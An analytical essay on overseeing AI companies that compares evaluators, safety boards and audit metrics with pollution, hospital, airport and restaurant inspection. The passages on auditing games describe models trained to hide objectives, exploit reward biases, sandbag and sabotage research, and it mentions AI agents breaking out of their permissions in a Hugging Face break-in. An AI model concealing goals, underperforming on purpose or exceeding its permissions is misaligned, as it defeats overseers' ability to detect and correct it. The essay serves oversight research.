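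Friendships can also affect evaluators' judgment, even without any threat to their access. Changing who pays would not remove that influence, though assigning evaluators who had not recently worked with the company might help. Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is documented, and so are some evaluators' personal ties to those companies. There does not yet seem to be a well-documented case of a company ending an evaluator's access because of a critical report, so the effect of that threat on what evaluators write is inferred.

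### Proposed rules for independent auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the problem well but have an interest in what the rules require.

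Some of the other proposals resemble the changes in Gujarat:

| Change in Gujarat | Closest proposal for AI |
|---|---|
| The researchers assign the auditor | Standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor |
| A central pool pays a fixed fee | Urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company |
| Independent staff repeat some readings | Public assessments of the quality of audits, and a body that oversees auditors |
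| Accurate auditors earn more | Auditors can lose their accreditation |

The AI proposals do less about who chooses and pays the auditor. Standard terms could stop a company from offering a lenient auditor a better deal, but the company might still choose the auditor it expected to be lenient. Gujarat already had certificates, penalties for false reports and a limit on how long a firm could audit the same factory, yet 29% of readings were false. This suggests that formal rules may do little when clients choose and pay their auditors and hardly anyone checks the work, although the experiment did not test each rule.

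Copying the Gujarat system for AI would be difficult, though. In its second year, 34 audit firms were working at the factories in the study, and they all did much the same job. Only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model in depth, and they specialise, so a lottery might send biosecurity experts to investigate deception. A public body could instead choose from a short list of qualified evaluators for each kind of risk and pay them from a levy on all large developers. It would also need legal power to require access, since a company that disliked the choice could otherwise refuse to cooperate.

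Accuracy is also harder to reward because nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney 10 days later. A second team could repeat a test or check whether the evidence supports a conclusion, but this would catch careless work more easily than an overly lenient judgment about risk.

Publishing more of the evidence would help with those judgments. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues that outside scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent, and companies would find it harder to use overly friendly ones. This would not require a new regulator or funding source, but it depends on what companies let evaluators publish, as Anthropic's redactions in November showed.

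### A critical review of Anthropic

METR's recent work partly tests whether dependence on a company keeps an evaluator quiet. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue goals nobody intended, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

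Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

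This is serious criticism, because a risk kept low only by a model's limited capability may rise with the next model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed publication without redacting anything. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and say none of their conclusions changed in the process.

METR had also criticised Anthropic earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR again agreed about the level of risk but said the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It published both the original review and an updated version, and explained the differences.

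Five months later, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR much deeper access. In this case, at least, an evaluator kept its place despite repeatedly criticizing the company. That is evidence against the strongest form of the worry, that an evaluator has to praise a company to be invited back.

These reviews are weaker evidence that METR would say so if it thought the risk was unacceptable. In each, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its overall estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An honest evaluator would write such reviews if the risk was low and the arguments were poor, and so would an evaluator that felt free to criticise an argument but not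 to call for a halt.

Some invented probabilities show how far one critical review should change a reader's mind. Suppose an independent evaluator would publish a review this critical 60% of the time, and one that was anxious to keep its access would do so 20% of the time. A reader who began with even odds on which kind METR was should then think there is a 75% chance that it is independent:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

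Agreement that the risk is low should not move the reader at all if both kinds of evaluator would have agreed.

The review also covered only one part of Anthropic's report and relied entirely on the company's internal version of it. According to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure was in another part, on chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic had left about 133 million conversations with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Even an independent reviewer can miss a problem outside the section it has agreed to examine.

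Outsiders also see only the reviews that companies let evaluators publish, so they might never learn of a harsher review that a company had vetoed. A veto would be harder to justify if someone other than the company's management commissioned the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it when the report came out, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

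Evaluators could also announce every review when they begin it, along with its scope and expected date. A company could still delay or block publication, but outsiders would know that a review was missing and could ask why.

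## Safety boards and the absence of visible failure

A safety board with formal authority can overrule an AI company's managers, unlike an evaluator, which the company can replace if it dislikes it. Board members usually have other jobs, rarely test anything themselves, and rely on summaries written by the people they oversee. Outsiders have little to judge a board by. There are no inspections to count, and if the board approves 20 launches and nothing goes wrong, it may have judged well or been lucky. People therefore tend to ask what a board was doing only after a public failure.

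A board may never hear about a danger that staff have noticed. Suppose warnings must go through three levels of management, and each level passes on 70% of those it receives. The board will hear only 34% of them (0.7³), even if nobody hides anything. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that the ExploitGym test did not need to stop, a manager who heard that advice would have had little reason to alert the board.

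### What hospital board chairs believed

Hospital boards also depend on managers for information, and researchers have compared what board chairs believed with independent figures. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, surveyed the board chairs of American non-profit hospitals. According to AHCJ (2009), an association of health journalists, they approached 1,000 chairs, and 722 took part.

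The chairs ranked six issues, which HealthLeaders Media lists as quality of care, finance, operations, business strategy, patient satisfaction and benefit to the community. Fewer than half put quality in their top two. Only 44% said quality was one of their two main criteria for judging their chief executive (O'Reilly, 2009). Few had any training in quality of care.

The researchers then looked up each hospital's scores from the Hospital Quality Alliance, a national programme that published measures of care. Hospitals whose boards prioritised quality had better scores. But the chairs tended to think their hospitals were much better than they were.

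Jha et al. repeated the survey in England, where 132 of 171 chairs replied. English chairs knew more about quality and spent more of their time on it, but they overestimated their hospitals about as badly. One possible reason is that boards see their own hospital's figures without a comparison. A chair who learns that 90% of patients received the right treatment may be pleased if she doesn't know that the typical hospital achieves 95%.

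These surveys do not show that a more attentive board improves care. Good managers may run better wards and also bring their boards more information about quality. The board of a hospital with sound finances may have more time to discuss quality. The chairs were also describing their own boards and may have exaggerated how interested those boards were in quality.

The link between boards' attention and hospitals' scores was generally weaker in England. That could mean attention matters less than the American survey suggested, or that English boards were too alike for differences to show. Tsai, Jha and Gawande (2015) found a strong relationship between clinical quality and the practices of boards and managers, but they also relied on surveys. A firmer answer would require a trial that trained randomly chosen boards and, a few years later, compared care at their hospitals with care at others.

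### What the board watched at Mid Staffordshire

A notorious failure of a hospital board in England occurred at Mid Staffordshire, the organisation that ran Stafford Hospital. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis examined care there between January 2005 and March 2009. Public Finance's *Trust board slammed for Stafford Hospital’s ‘shocking’ care failings* (2013) reports the inquiry's finding that staff routinely neglected patients, leaving some unwashed for up to a month and often giving pain relief late or not at all. The first volume of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry traces warning signs back to 2001.

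According to a summary by HFMA, an association of health service finance staff, Francis concluded that the failure came partly from the board's focus on national waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and an application for foundation trust status. Foundation status gives a hospital more independence from central government, and winning it is a public success for the directors. Mid Staffordshire won it in 2008, while patients were still suffering. RSSB, a rail safety body, lists false reassurance from outside assessments among the inquiry's themes.

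Waiting times could improve while care got worse, and a director who read only the waiting figures would have seen progress. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. HSJ, a health management journal, describes an earlier official investigation that found the hospital treating people with minor illnesses before seriously ill ones to meet this limit.

Other English hospitals faced the same waiting targets and most did not fail their patients so badly, so the board's choice of measures cannot be the whole explanation. Francis also blamed a culture that tolerated poor standards, and doctors who had withdrawn from management. Smith and Chambers (2019) call the case a profound failure of governance and leadership. The case is strong evidence that a board can watch its chosen figures closely and miss widespread suffering, but a single case is little guide to how often this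 happens.

### Blame for harm and blame for delay

A board that has to approve a product can make two mistakes. It can approve something harmful, or hold back something safe. Let *p* be the probability that a launch causes serious harm, *H* the size of that harm and *D* the cost of delaying a safe product. A board that cared only about the public would approve the launch if

*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*.

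If the harm is nine times as costly as the delay, the board should approve any launch with a risk below 10%.

Directors also care about their reputations. Suppose people trace a share *a* of the harm to the board and blame it for a share *b* of the cost of delay. A board that thought only about blame would approve the launch if *p* was below

*bD* / (*aH* + *bD*).

The table shows the highest risk such a board would accept. It assumes that people attribute sudden, newsworthy harm entirely to the board, but only a tenth of gradual harm.

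| Who notices a needless delay | Highest risk accepted, newsworthy harm | Highest risk accepted, gradual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who matters to the board (*b* = 1) | 10% | 53% |
| Hardly anyone (*b* = 0.1) | 1.1% | 10% |

The first row resembles a company where the launch schedule dominates. Managers complain about every lost week, so the board approves products that are more likely than not to cause gradual harm. In the second row, people who would have benefited from a product never learn what they missed. The board becomes far too strict about newsworthy harms and, by coincidence, sets the right limit for gradual ones. In both rows, the board gets more credit for an hour spent on newsworthy harms than for an hour spent on gradual ones.

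Delays can become more visible, as they did at the US Food and Drug Administration when the 1992 fee law gave the agency a financial reason to avoid them.

Gradual harm can also become newsworthy when somebody can identify a victim. Slightly worse advice to millions of chatbot users may never produce an identifiable case, but harm to a particular teenager can lead to a lawsuit. A board that waits for such cases will act late, and may then fix the problem only for people like the victim.

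A board may still be right to concentrate on sudden disasters if they are much worse than gradual harms. But a disaster can start with small events that nobody thinks worth reporting. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, started with notes on an internal server. Researchers do not yet seem to have measured how AI safety boards divide their attention, so applying this model to them is an inference.

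### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit foundation and the for-profit company it controls. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation, whose board set out the committee's authority in September 2024. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it a condition of the company's restructuring that the committee keep its powers.

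Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract gives the committee, in effect, the right to approve the company's safety decisions. On these questions, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power to halt releases.

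The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said its remit covered far more than existential dangers, and Fortune (2025) gave the example of a chatbot so poorly designed that it damages people's mental health. The committee therefore has the authority to deal with gradual harms, though OpenAI has not published its definition of a "safety and security" decision.

The committee depends heavily on the company for information. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations, as Peters reported. Kolter can now attend OpenAI's board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly see, but he would still miss anything that managers kept from them.

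Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that the members are part-time and that there is no public evidence that they have staff to support their oversight. The memorandum requires the company to provide the resources the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board makes the final decision in a dispute. But nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical review.

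Two other accounts concern what reaches a board. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). That board was separate from the committee. Later, three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They believed that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to a dispute, but if they are right, the committee will hear fewer warnings, however wide its formal rights are.

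The clearest public evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, without pushback from the company, and that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

A count of formal delays would be a poor measure of a safety board's work. It would leave out the many times a question was enough without a formal delay, and the launches that went smoothly because staff had expected hard questions and fixed the problems beforehand. A board that wanted a higher count could also turn routine questions into formal requests.

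In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reports that the model had fallen short on staying within its assigned task and permissions, the type of failure that had made headlines in July. The decision fits the idea that a visible failure redirects attention, but the July break-in was also a good reason to worry about that behaviour. It is unclear whether the committee took part.

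The committee's role in the events before the break-in is also unknown. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) proposed judging AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% over the next three years. Results will be hard to use because, even on that estimate, such a loss of control is unlikely. Its absence would therefore be weak evidence that the committee had done its job. Behaviour is easier to check, for example by asking whether a company published its evidence and kept its promises.

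### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust influences the company mainly through the board of directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats was vacant in October. The chief executive can break a tied vote. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees are independent of the company's managers and investors and hold no shares in it.

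Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions, but outsiders cannot check the terms because the trust agreement is secret and the trust does not have to make any public filings about it. Little is publicly known about what the trustees see. It matters whether they read internal material or only a summary, because METR needed the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report to find the examples that lowered its opinion of the company's monitoring.

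The trust does not appear to publish any measure of its work. Its most visible acts are appointments, and counting those would reward it for filling seats quickly. A better measure would be whether its directors had changed a decision on safety grounds, but nobody outside can check that. Without a measure, trustees may worry mostly about their reputations, which would give them a strong reason to avoid association with a scandal and less reason to press managers about a harm that may never be traced to them.

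Anthropic's planned stock market listing will put more pressure on this arrangement, as Kahn notes in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). The directors will see the share price change daily but will have no comparable figure for dangers avoided. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that a new entity will give the seven founders 50.1% of the votes. This majority would protect the founders from impatient shareholders, but their own mistakes could still harm the public.

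### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board publishes the most about its own work. It decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on its platforms, including posts made with AI, but its charter does not give it power to stop the release of an AI model. Users can appeal to it and Meta can refer cases, but the board often needs Meta's internal information to decide them.

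Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's wider policy recommendations. The board publishes its decisions with reasons and reports how many of its recommendations Meta has carried out.

A board judged by the number of its decisions would have reason to prefer simple cases. If judged by the share of its recommendations that Meta adopted, it could raise the figure by asking for small changes, or for changes Meta already planned. Internal auditors face the same temptation when organisations count how many of their recommendations managers accept. A difficult recommendation that Meta rejected might have done more good than ten it accepted. There is no evidence here that the board chooses its cases or recommendations this way.

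| Board | Main power | Published measure of its own work | What rewarding a count could encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or halt a release | No regular measure known; two formal delays disclosed in court | Formal requests in place of early questions |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect four of seven directors | None known | Quick appointments |
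| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on individual posts | Decisions issued and recommendations adopted | Simple cases and easy recommendations |

### What the boards could publish

OpenAI's company must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, and had not issued its first when the Not For Private Gain coalition wrote in September. The memorandum does not require a separate report from the committee. The coalition wants the company to explain in its report when the committee used its powers, what resources it had and how it learned of safety incidents.

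Publishing a report could reveal a security weakness, and managers may speak less freely if they expect their words to become public. The committee could reduce both problems by waiting six months to publish and leaving out technical details.

It could also report how many days passed between staff first noticing a serious incident and the committee learning of it. At OpenAI, employees noticed the agents' message board about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Managers could shorten the delay by forwarding every alert, but five part-time directors could not read them all, so the committee would need its own staff to find the few that mattered.

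## Measuring overseers by what they miss

An overseer's own files do not list the dangers it failed to find, so most overseer metrics leave them out. There are four ways to estimate how many it missed: planting known problems and counting how many the overseer finds, repeating part of its work, studying the problems that other people find later, and inspecting a random sample of what it left unexamined. All four give rough figures and can be gamed, but an overseer cannot improve its result just by writing more reports.

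### Planting known problems

Suppose a tester hides 40 faults in a large computer program, and reviewers who do not know where the faults are find 30 of them. Their detection rate on planted faults is 75%. With only 40 faults, chance affects this rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%.

The reviewers also find 12 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the program contained about

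12 / 0.75 = 16

real faults, and the reviewers missed four. At a detection rate of 86% they would have missed about two, and at 60% about eight. The full uncertainty is larger, because chance also affects how many of the real faults they happened to find.

The estimate is too optimistic if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. If the reviewers catch 75% of planted faults but only 40% of real ones, the program had about 30 real faults and the reviewers missed 18. This error is likely because testers can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of, and the reviewers have probably thought of those too.

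Planting several versions of the same fault makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects, running each reviewer three times on every case. A reviewer that checked the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, and one that checked once found it in 14. If the reviewers were equally good, a gap this large would arise less than 2% of the time (p = 0.017), but that calculation treats repeated runs on the same case as independent.

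But the runs were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of reviewer and case, the reviewer either found the defect every time or never found it. When Kwon treated each case as a single unit, p rose to 0.0625, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. In another comparison it rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon would have needed 12 to 25 cases for a firm answer, and more runs of the same eight would not have helped.

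The 40 planted faults could have the same weakness. Suppose they are eight kinds of fault with five versions of each, and ρ is the correlation between versions of the same kind. They then carry about as much information as

40 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent faults. The reviewers still find 75% of them, but the range of plausible answers is much wider.

| Versions of the same fault | Worth how many independent faults | Detection rate (95% interval) | Real faults missed |
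|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 40 | 60% to 86% | 2 to 8 |
| Partly alike (ρ = 0.5) | 13 | 48% to 91% | 1 to 13 |
| Always found or missed together (ρ = 1) | 8 | 41% to 93% | 1 to 17 |

Reviewers can game this measure by learning the tester's style. If one person writes every planted fault, the faults may appear in similar places, and a manager who wants a better score can train the reviewers to look there. Their detection rate on planted faults would rise while real faults got less attention. Changing the testers and the kinds of fault each time makes this harder. Reviewers could also raise their score by reporting everything slightly odd, so the tester should include clean code and count the false alarms.

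### Covert tests at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs most American airport checkpoints, has undercover staff try to carry guns or simulated bombs past screeners. It uses these covert tests because counting the bags that screeners X-ray cannot show how many weapons they miss.

In 2015, investigators working for John Roth, the inspector general of the TSA's parent department, got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 tests, according to The Washington Times (2015). That is a detection rate of about 4%. Officials played down the result by implying that the investigators were trained to evade security. If they were, the tests were harder than catching an ordinary passenger with a gun, but perhaps no harder than catching a trained terrorist. By September the investigators had finished their report, which covered tests at eight airports. They blamed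 the failures on technology, procedures and human error, The Washington Times reported, and Roth said they had found "layers of security simply missing".

Counts of activity had shown no sign of a failure on this scale. They would also have made the inspector general's own office look good. Roth (2015) told senators that the office had published more than 115 reports on the TSA since 2004 and made hundreds of recommendations.

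The TSA's managers already had better evidence than these counts. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the agency's internal tests had produced similar results, so measuring the problem had not been enough to fix it. One reason may be that a failure rate does not show what to change. Seven years earlier, Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008) had reported that the TSA did not systematically record the weaknesses that let its testers through. Without those records, managers could not easily tell whether to retrain the screeners or replace the machines.

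The TSA also tests screeners with software that, according to FEDweek, adds fictional guns and explosives to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. The software can test screeners far more often than undercover staff can, but screeners might learn to recognise the images. The results were also incomplete. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the TSA make airports submit all of them. If the airports that left out results had poor scores, the national average would have been too high.

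The quality of test results also seems to depend on who runs the tests. Two TSA offices ran covert tests, and Defense Daily reports that the GAO trusted the results from the Inspections office, which used risk assessments to choose its tests. It did not trust those from the Security Operations office, which relied on professional judgment and could not ensure the quality of its results. The TSA was handing Security Operations' tests over to Inspections. The comparison is imperfect because Inspections mainly tested the technology and Security Operations mainly tested the screeners. The public cannot tell whether screening has since improved, because GAO's *Aviation Security* omits the test results, which are classified.

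### Searching AI models for hidden objectives

AI researchers run similar tests, called auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. Researchers call the flawed model a "model organism", after the laboratory animals that biologists use to study disease.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, one team trained a model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so, and other teams tried to find out what was wrong with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that the searching teams could use behavioural tests, analysis of the training data, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Samples of the training data were crucial, and the one team without them failed.

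Several experiments have followed, with different searchers and different flaws:

- Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, gave the same flawed model to AI agents.
- Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained two models to underperform on tests and three decoys to behave oddly without underperforming.
- Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, and mixed them with two that had no such training.
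- Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models.

| Experiment | Who searched, and with what | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | Four human teams, three of them with training data | Three teams found it |
| Same model, 2025 | AI agents with chat, data search and interpretability tools | Found in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings |
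| Underperforming models, 2025 | One human team, for 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Same models, 2025 | Same team, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Saboteurs, 2026 | One researcher with an automated auditor, for up to two hours | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
| AuditBench, 2026 | An AI agent with ordinary chat | 35.5% of attempts |
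| AuditBench, 2026 | The same agent with the most useful extra tool | 58.0% of attempts |

The two-hour success and the 240-hour failure differ mainly in how well the models hid their flaws. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and some of them stated their plans outright. The underperforming models closely imitated a weaker model, and their makers were trying to beat the searchers. The searchers were more than 90% confident that all three decoys were underperforming. In their report, they described one of the models that really was underperforming as "the only model that should be deployed", according to the online summary *Auditing games for sandbagging*. Even counting a trial round, there were only ten models and one team of searchers, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge is too few to estimate a detection rate.

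The saboteur experiment is still useful as a minimum standard. It tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model, and the searcher, Sam Bowman, plays a similar role in the real audits. It also showed that an evaluation team that reports only average scores can miss saboteurs. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores much like those of the harmless models, but Bowman found clear evidence against them by reading the individual transcripts with the most worrying scores.

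In AuditBench, the way the researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected how often the agent found it. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22% on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours. These figures are generous because the agent could make ten guesses in each attempt. Treating the 56 models as 56 independent dangers would also repeat the mistake that Kwon corrected.

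These experiments all tested search methods, not anyone's job performance, and the searchers knew they were playing a game. An evaluation team working on an ordinary release might be less suspicious, so its detection rate could be lower.

### How far planted behaviours resemble real ones

Training a flaw into a model can leave traces that a natural flaw would not. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave searchers pairs of similar models, one of which had a harmful behaviour. In one round, the searchers immediately saw that one model had extra components, which another team had added to train it to give false medical advice. This told the searchers which model was probably harmful, but not what was wrong with it. In most rounds with language models, they needed hints to find the harmful behaviour.

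In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as favouring Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each habit about equally often. The habits were still much easier to find with interpretability tools in some models than in others. They were often hardest to find when the researchers blended them into a model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real flaws arise.

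Tools that score well on planted flaws may also help less with natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier auditing games and tested them on behaviours nobody had planted. An AI predictor had to judge whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. A planted flaw often appears in the model's internal activity as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural one is usually in the conversation itself. The tools may still be useful for audits, because finding a flaw is a different task from predicting the effect of a change.

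*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three requirements for a realistic planted behaviour. The model should reliably show the behaviour in the intended situations, keep its general abilities, and give no obvious signs of tampering in its writing or internal activity. Planted flaws that met these requirements would be a fairer test, but they would still be limited to flaws that somebody had imagined.

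Searchers can also adapt to a particular test. Anthropic improved its auditing agents using the same hidden-objective model it then tested them on. It took precautions and acknowledged that the results might be unrepresentative. A less scrupulous company could tune its agents to a public set of flawed models and advertise the detection rate.

### Back-checks and new inspectors

Back-checks, like those on pollution readings in Gujarat, can show what overseers miss without anyone inventing problems for them to find. Suppose a second team searches a part of a system that the first team has already checked and finds 10 real faults, 6 of which the first team had reported. The first team's detection rate there is about 60%, so if it had reported 12 faults in all, there were probably about 20.

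This works only if the two searches are independent. If both teams use the same tools, they will tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, so the first team's detection rate will look too high. The first team could also take extra care over work it expects someone to repeat. The person running the back-check should therefore wait until the first team has submitted its report, then choose at random which work to repeat.

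Florida restaurant inspections provide a natural version of this test, because a new inspector sometimes replaces one who knows the restaurant. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied 426,831 inspections of 60,976 restaurants. Inspectors new to a restaurant recorded an average of 9.4 violations, 27% more than inspectors who had been there before. The number fell sharply when the same inspector returned.

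Some of this gap may come from inspectors' different standards. They varied widely in how many violations they recorded and which kinds they looked for, so a restaurant could learn what its usual inspector cared about and neglect the rest. But after Jin and Lee accounted for those differences, a new inspector still recorded 13% to 18% more violations than the previous one had on a second visit. They think inspectors probably pay closer attention on their first visit to a restaurant.

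Bribery is a less likely explanation. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, and a separate office set the amount, so restaurants had little to gain from a friendly inspector. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the possibility that managers sent new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. The researchers could not observe how many violations each restaurant really had, so the 27% is a difference in the violations inspectors recorded, not in their detection rates.

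Training could make inspectors' standards more alike, but it would not stop their attention from fading on later visits. Rotating inspectors addresses both problems, and in Florida it would not have required more inspections.

AI evaluators might also become less attentive to a company they know well, though this is inferred from restaurant inspectors. Rotation would take more time in AI, because evaluators have to learn a company's systems and find out which employees can answer their questions. A compromise would be to replace part of a team each year and ask the newcomers to examine something their colleagues had already approved, without first reading their colleagues' assessment.

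### Problems that others find later

Whenever a serious problem comes to light, someone can go back to the last review and ask whether the overseer should have found it. Researchers judged American drug reviews in much this way when they counted safety warnings added after approval. If an evaluation team reported 12 problems in a model and other people found three more within a year, the team's detection rate was at most

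12 / (12 + 3) = 80%.

It may have been much lower, because further problems may never come to light or may take longer than a year. The figure also depends on how hard other people look. A popular model will have more of its flaws exposed than an obscure one, so a team that tests popular models will look worse. This is another form of surveillance bias. Comparing reviews after the same length of time, and for models with similar numbers of users, would reduce this problem.

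Knowing why overseers missed something is often more useful than knowing how many things they missed. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts in 2026 missed an incident because it did not cover the relevant records, so a wider search would have helped. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in but did not grasp their importance, so they needed a better way to follow up on them.

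Hindsight can make such reviews unfair. After their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried more ways of finding the underperforming models. Some looked promising, but they warned that a method's success after the answers are known is weak evidence that the searchers could have won with it. A reviewer should therefore judge a team by what it could have found with the information and time it had.

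An overseer could protect its record by defining its task so narrowly that every later discovery fell outside it, or by claiming that the problem arose after the review. That second claim is easier to test in AI than in most fields, because a company can store the exact version of a model that the evaluators tested and check whether it already had the flaw. Overseers would also have an incentive to discourage other people from looking for problems they missed, so someone else should collect reports of problems found later.

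### Random samples alongside targeted work

Targeted inspections usually find more problems per visit than random ones, as they did in Gujarat, but they reveal little about the places that inspectors never suspected. A small random sample of those places can fill the gap. Suppose an inspectorate visits the 100 most suspicious of 1,000 sites and finds serious problems at 40. It then visits 60 of the other 900 at random and finds problems at three, or 5%. That suggests about 45 problem sites among the 900, so the targeted visits found

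40 / (40 + 45) = 47%

of the total. With only 60 random visits, the number of problem sites outside the targeted group could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 125. Even that is much more informative than knowing that 40% of targeted visits found something.

The method can also uncover problems in AI models that nobody thought to test for. Karvonen and colleagues ran AI models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and used another AI model to look for unexpected behaviour. In 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. It made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the researchers renamed the code's "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors. A full investigation of a behaviour like this cost about $1 to $2, so an evaluation team could afford many.

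Random samples often miss rare behaviour. If 1% of a model's transcripts show sabotage, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance. This is why Bowman did better by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Random samples also fail when the evidence isn't visible in the transcript. The British AI Security Institute reports that neither automated tools nor people reading random transcripts could spot the underperforming models, which gave no obvious hints.

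This measure also rewards inspectors for checking the random sample carelessly, because the fewer problems they find there, the better their targeted work appears to have been. Other people should therefore choose the sites or transcripts for the random sample and inspect them.

### Who could run these tests for AI

No single organisation has everything it would need. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that companies' internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

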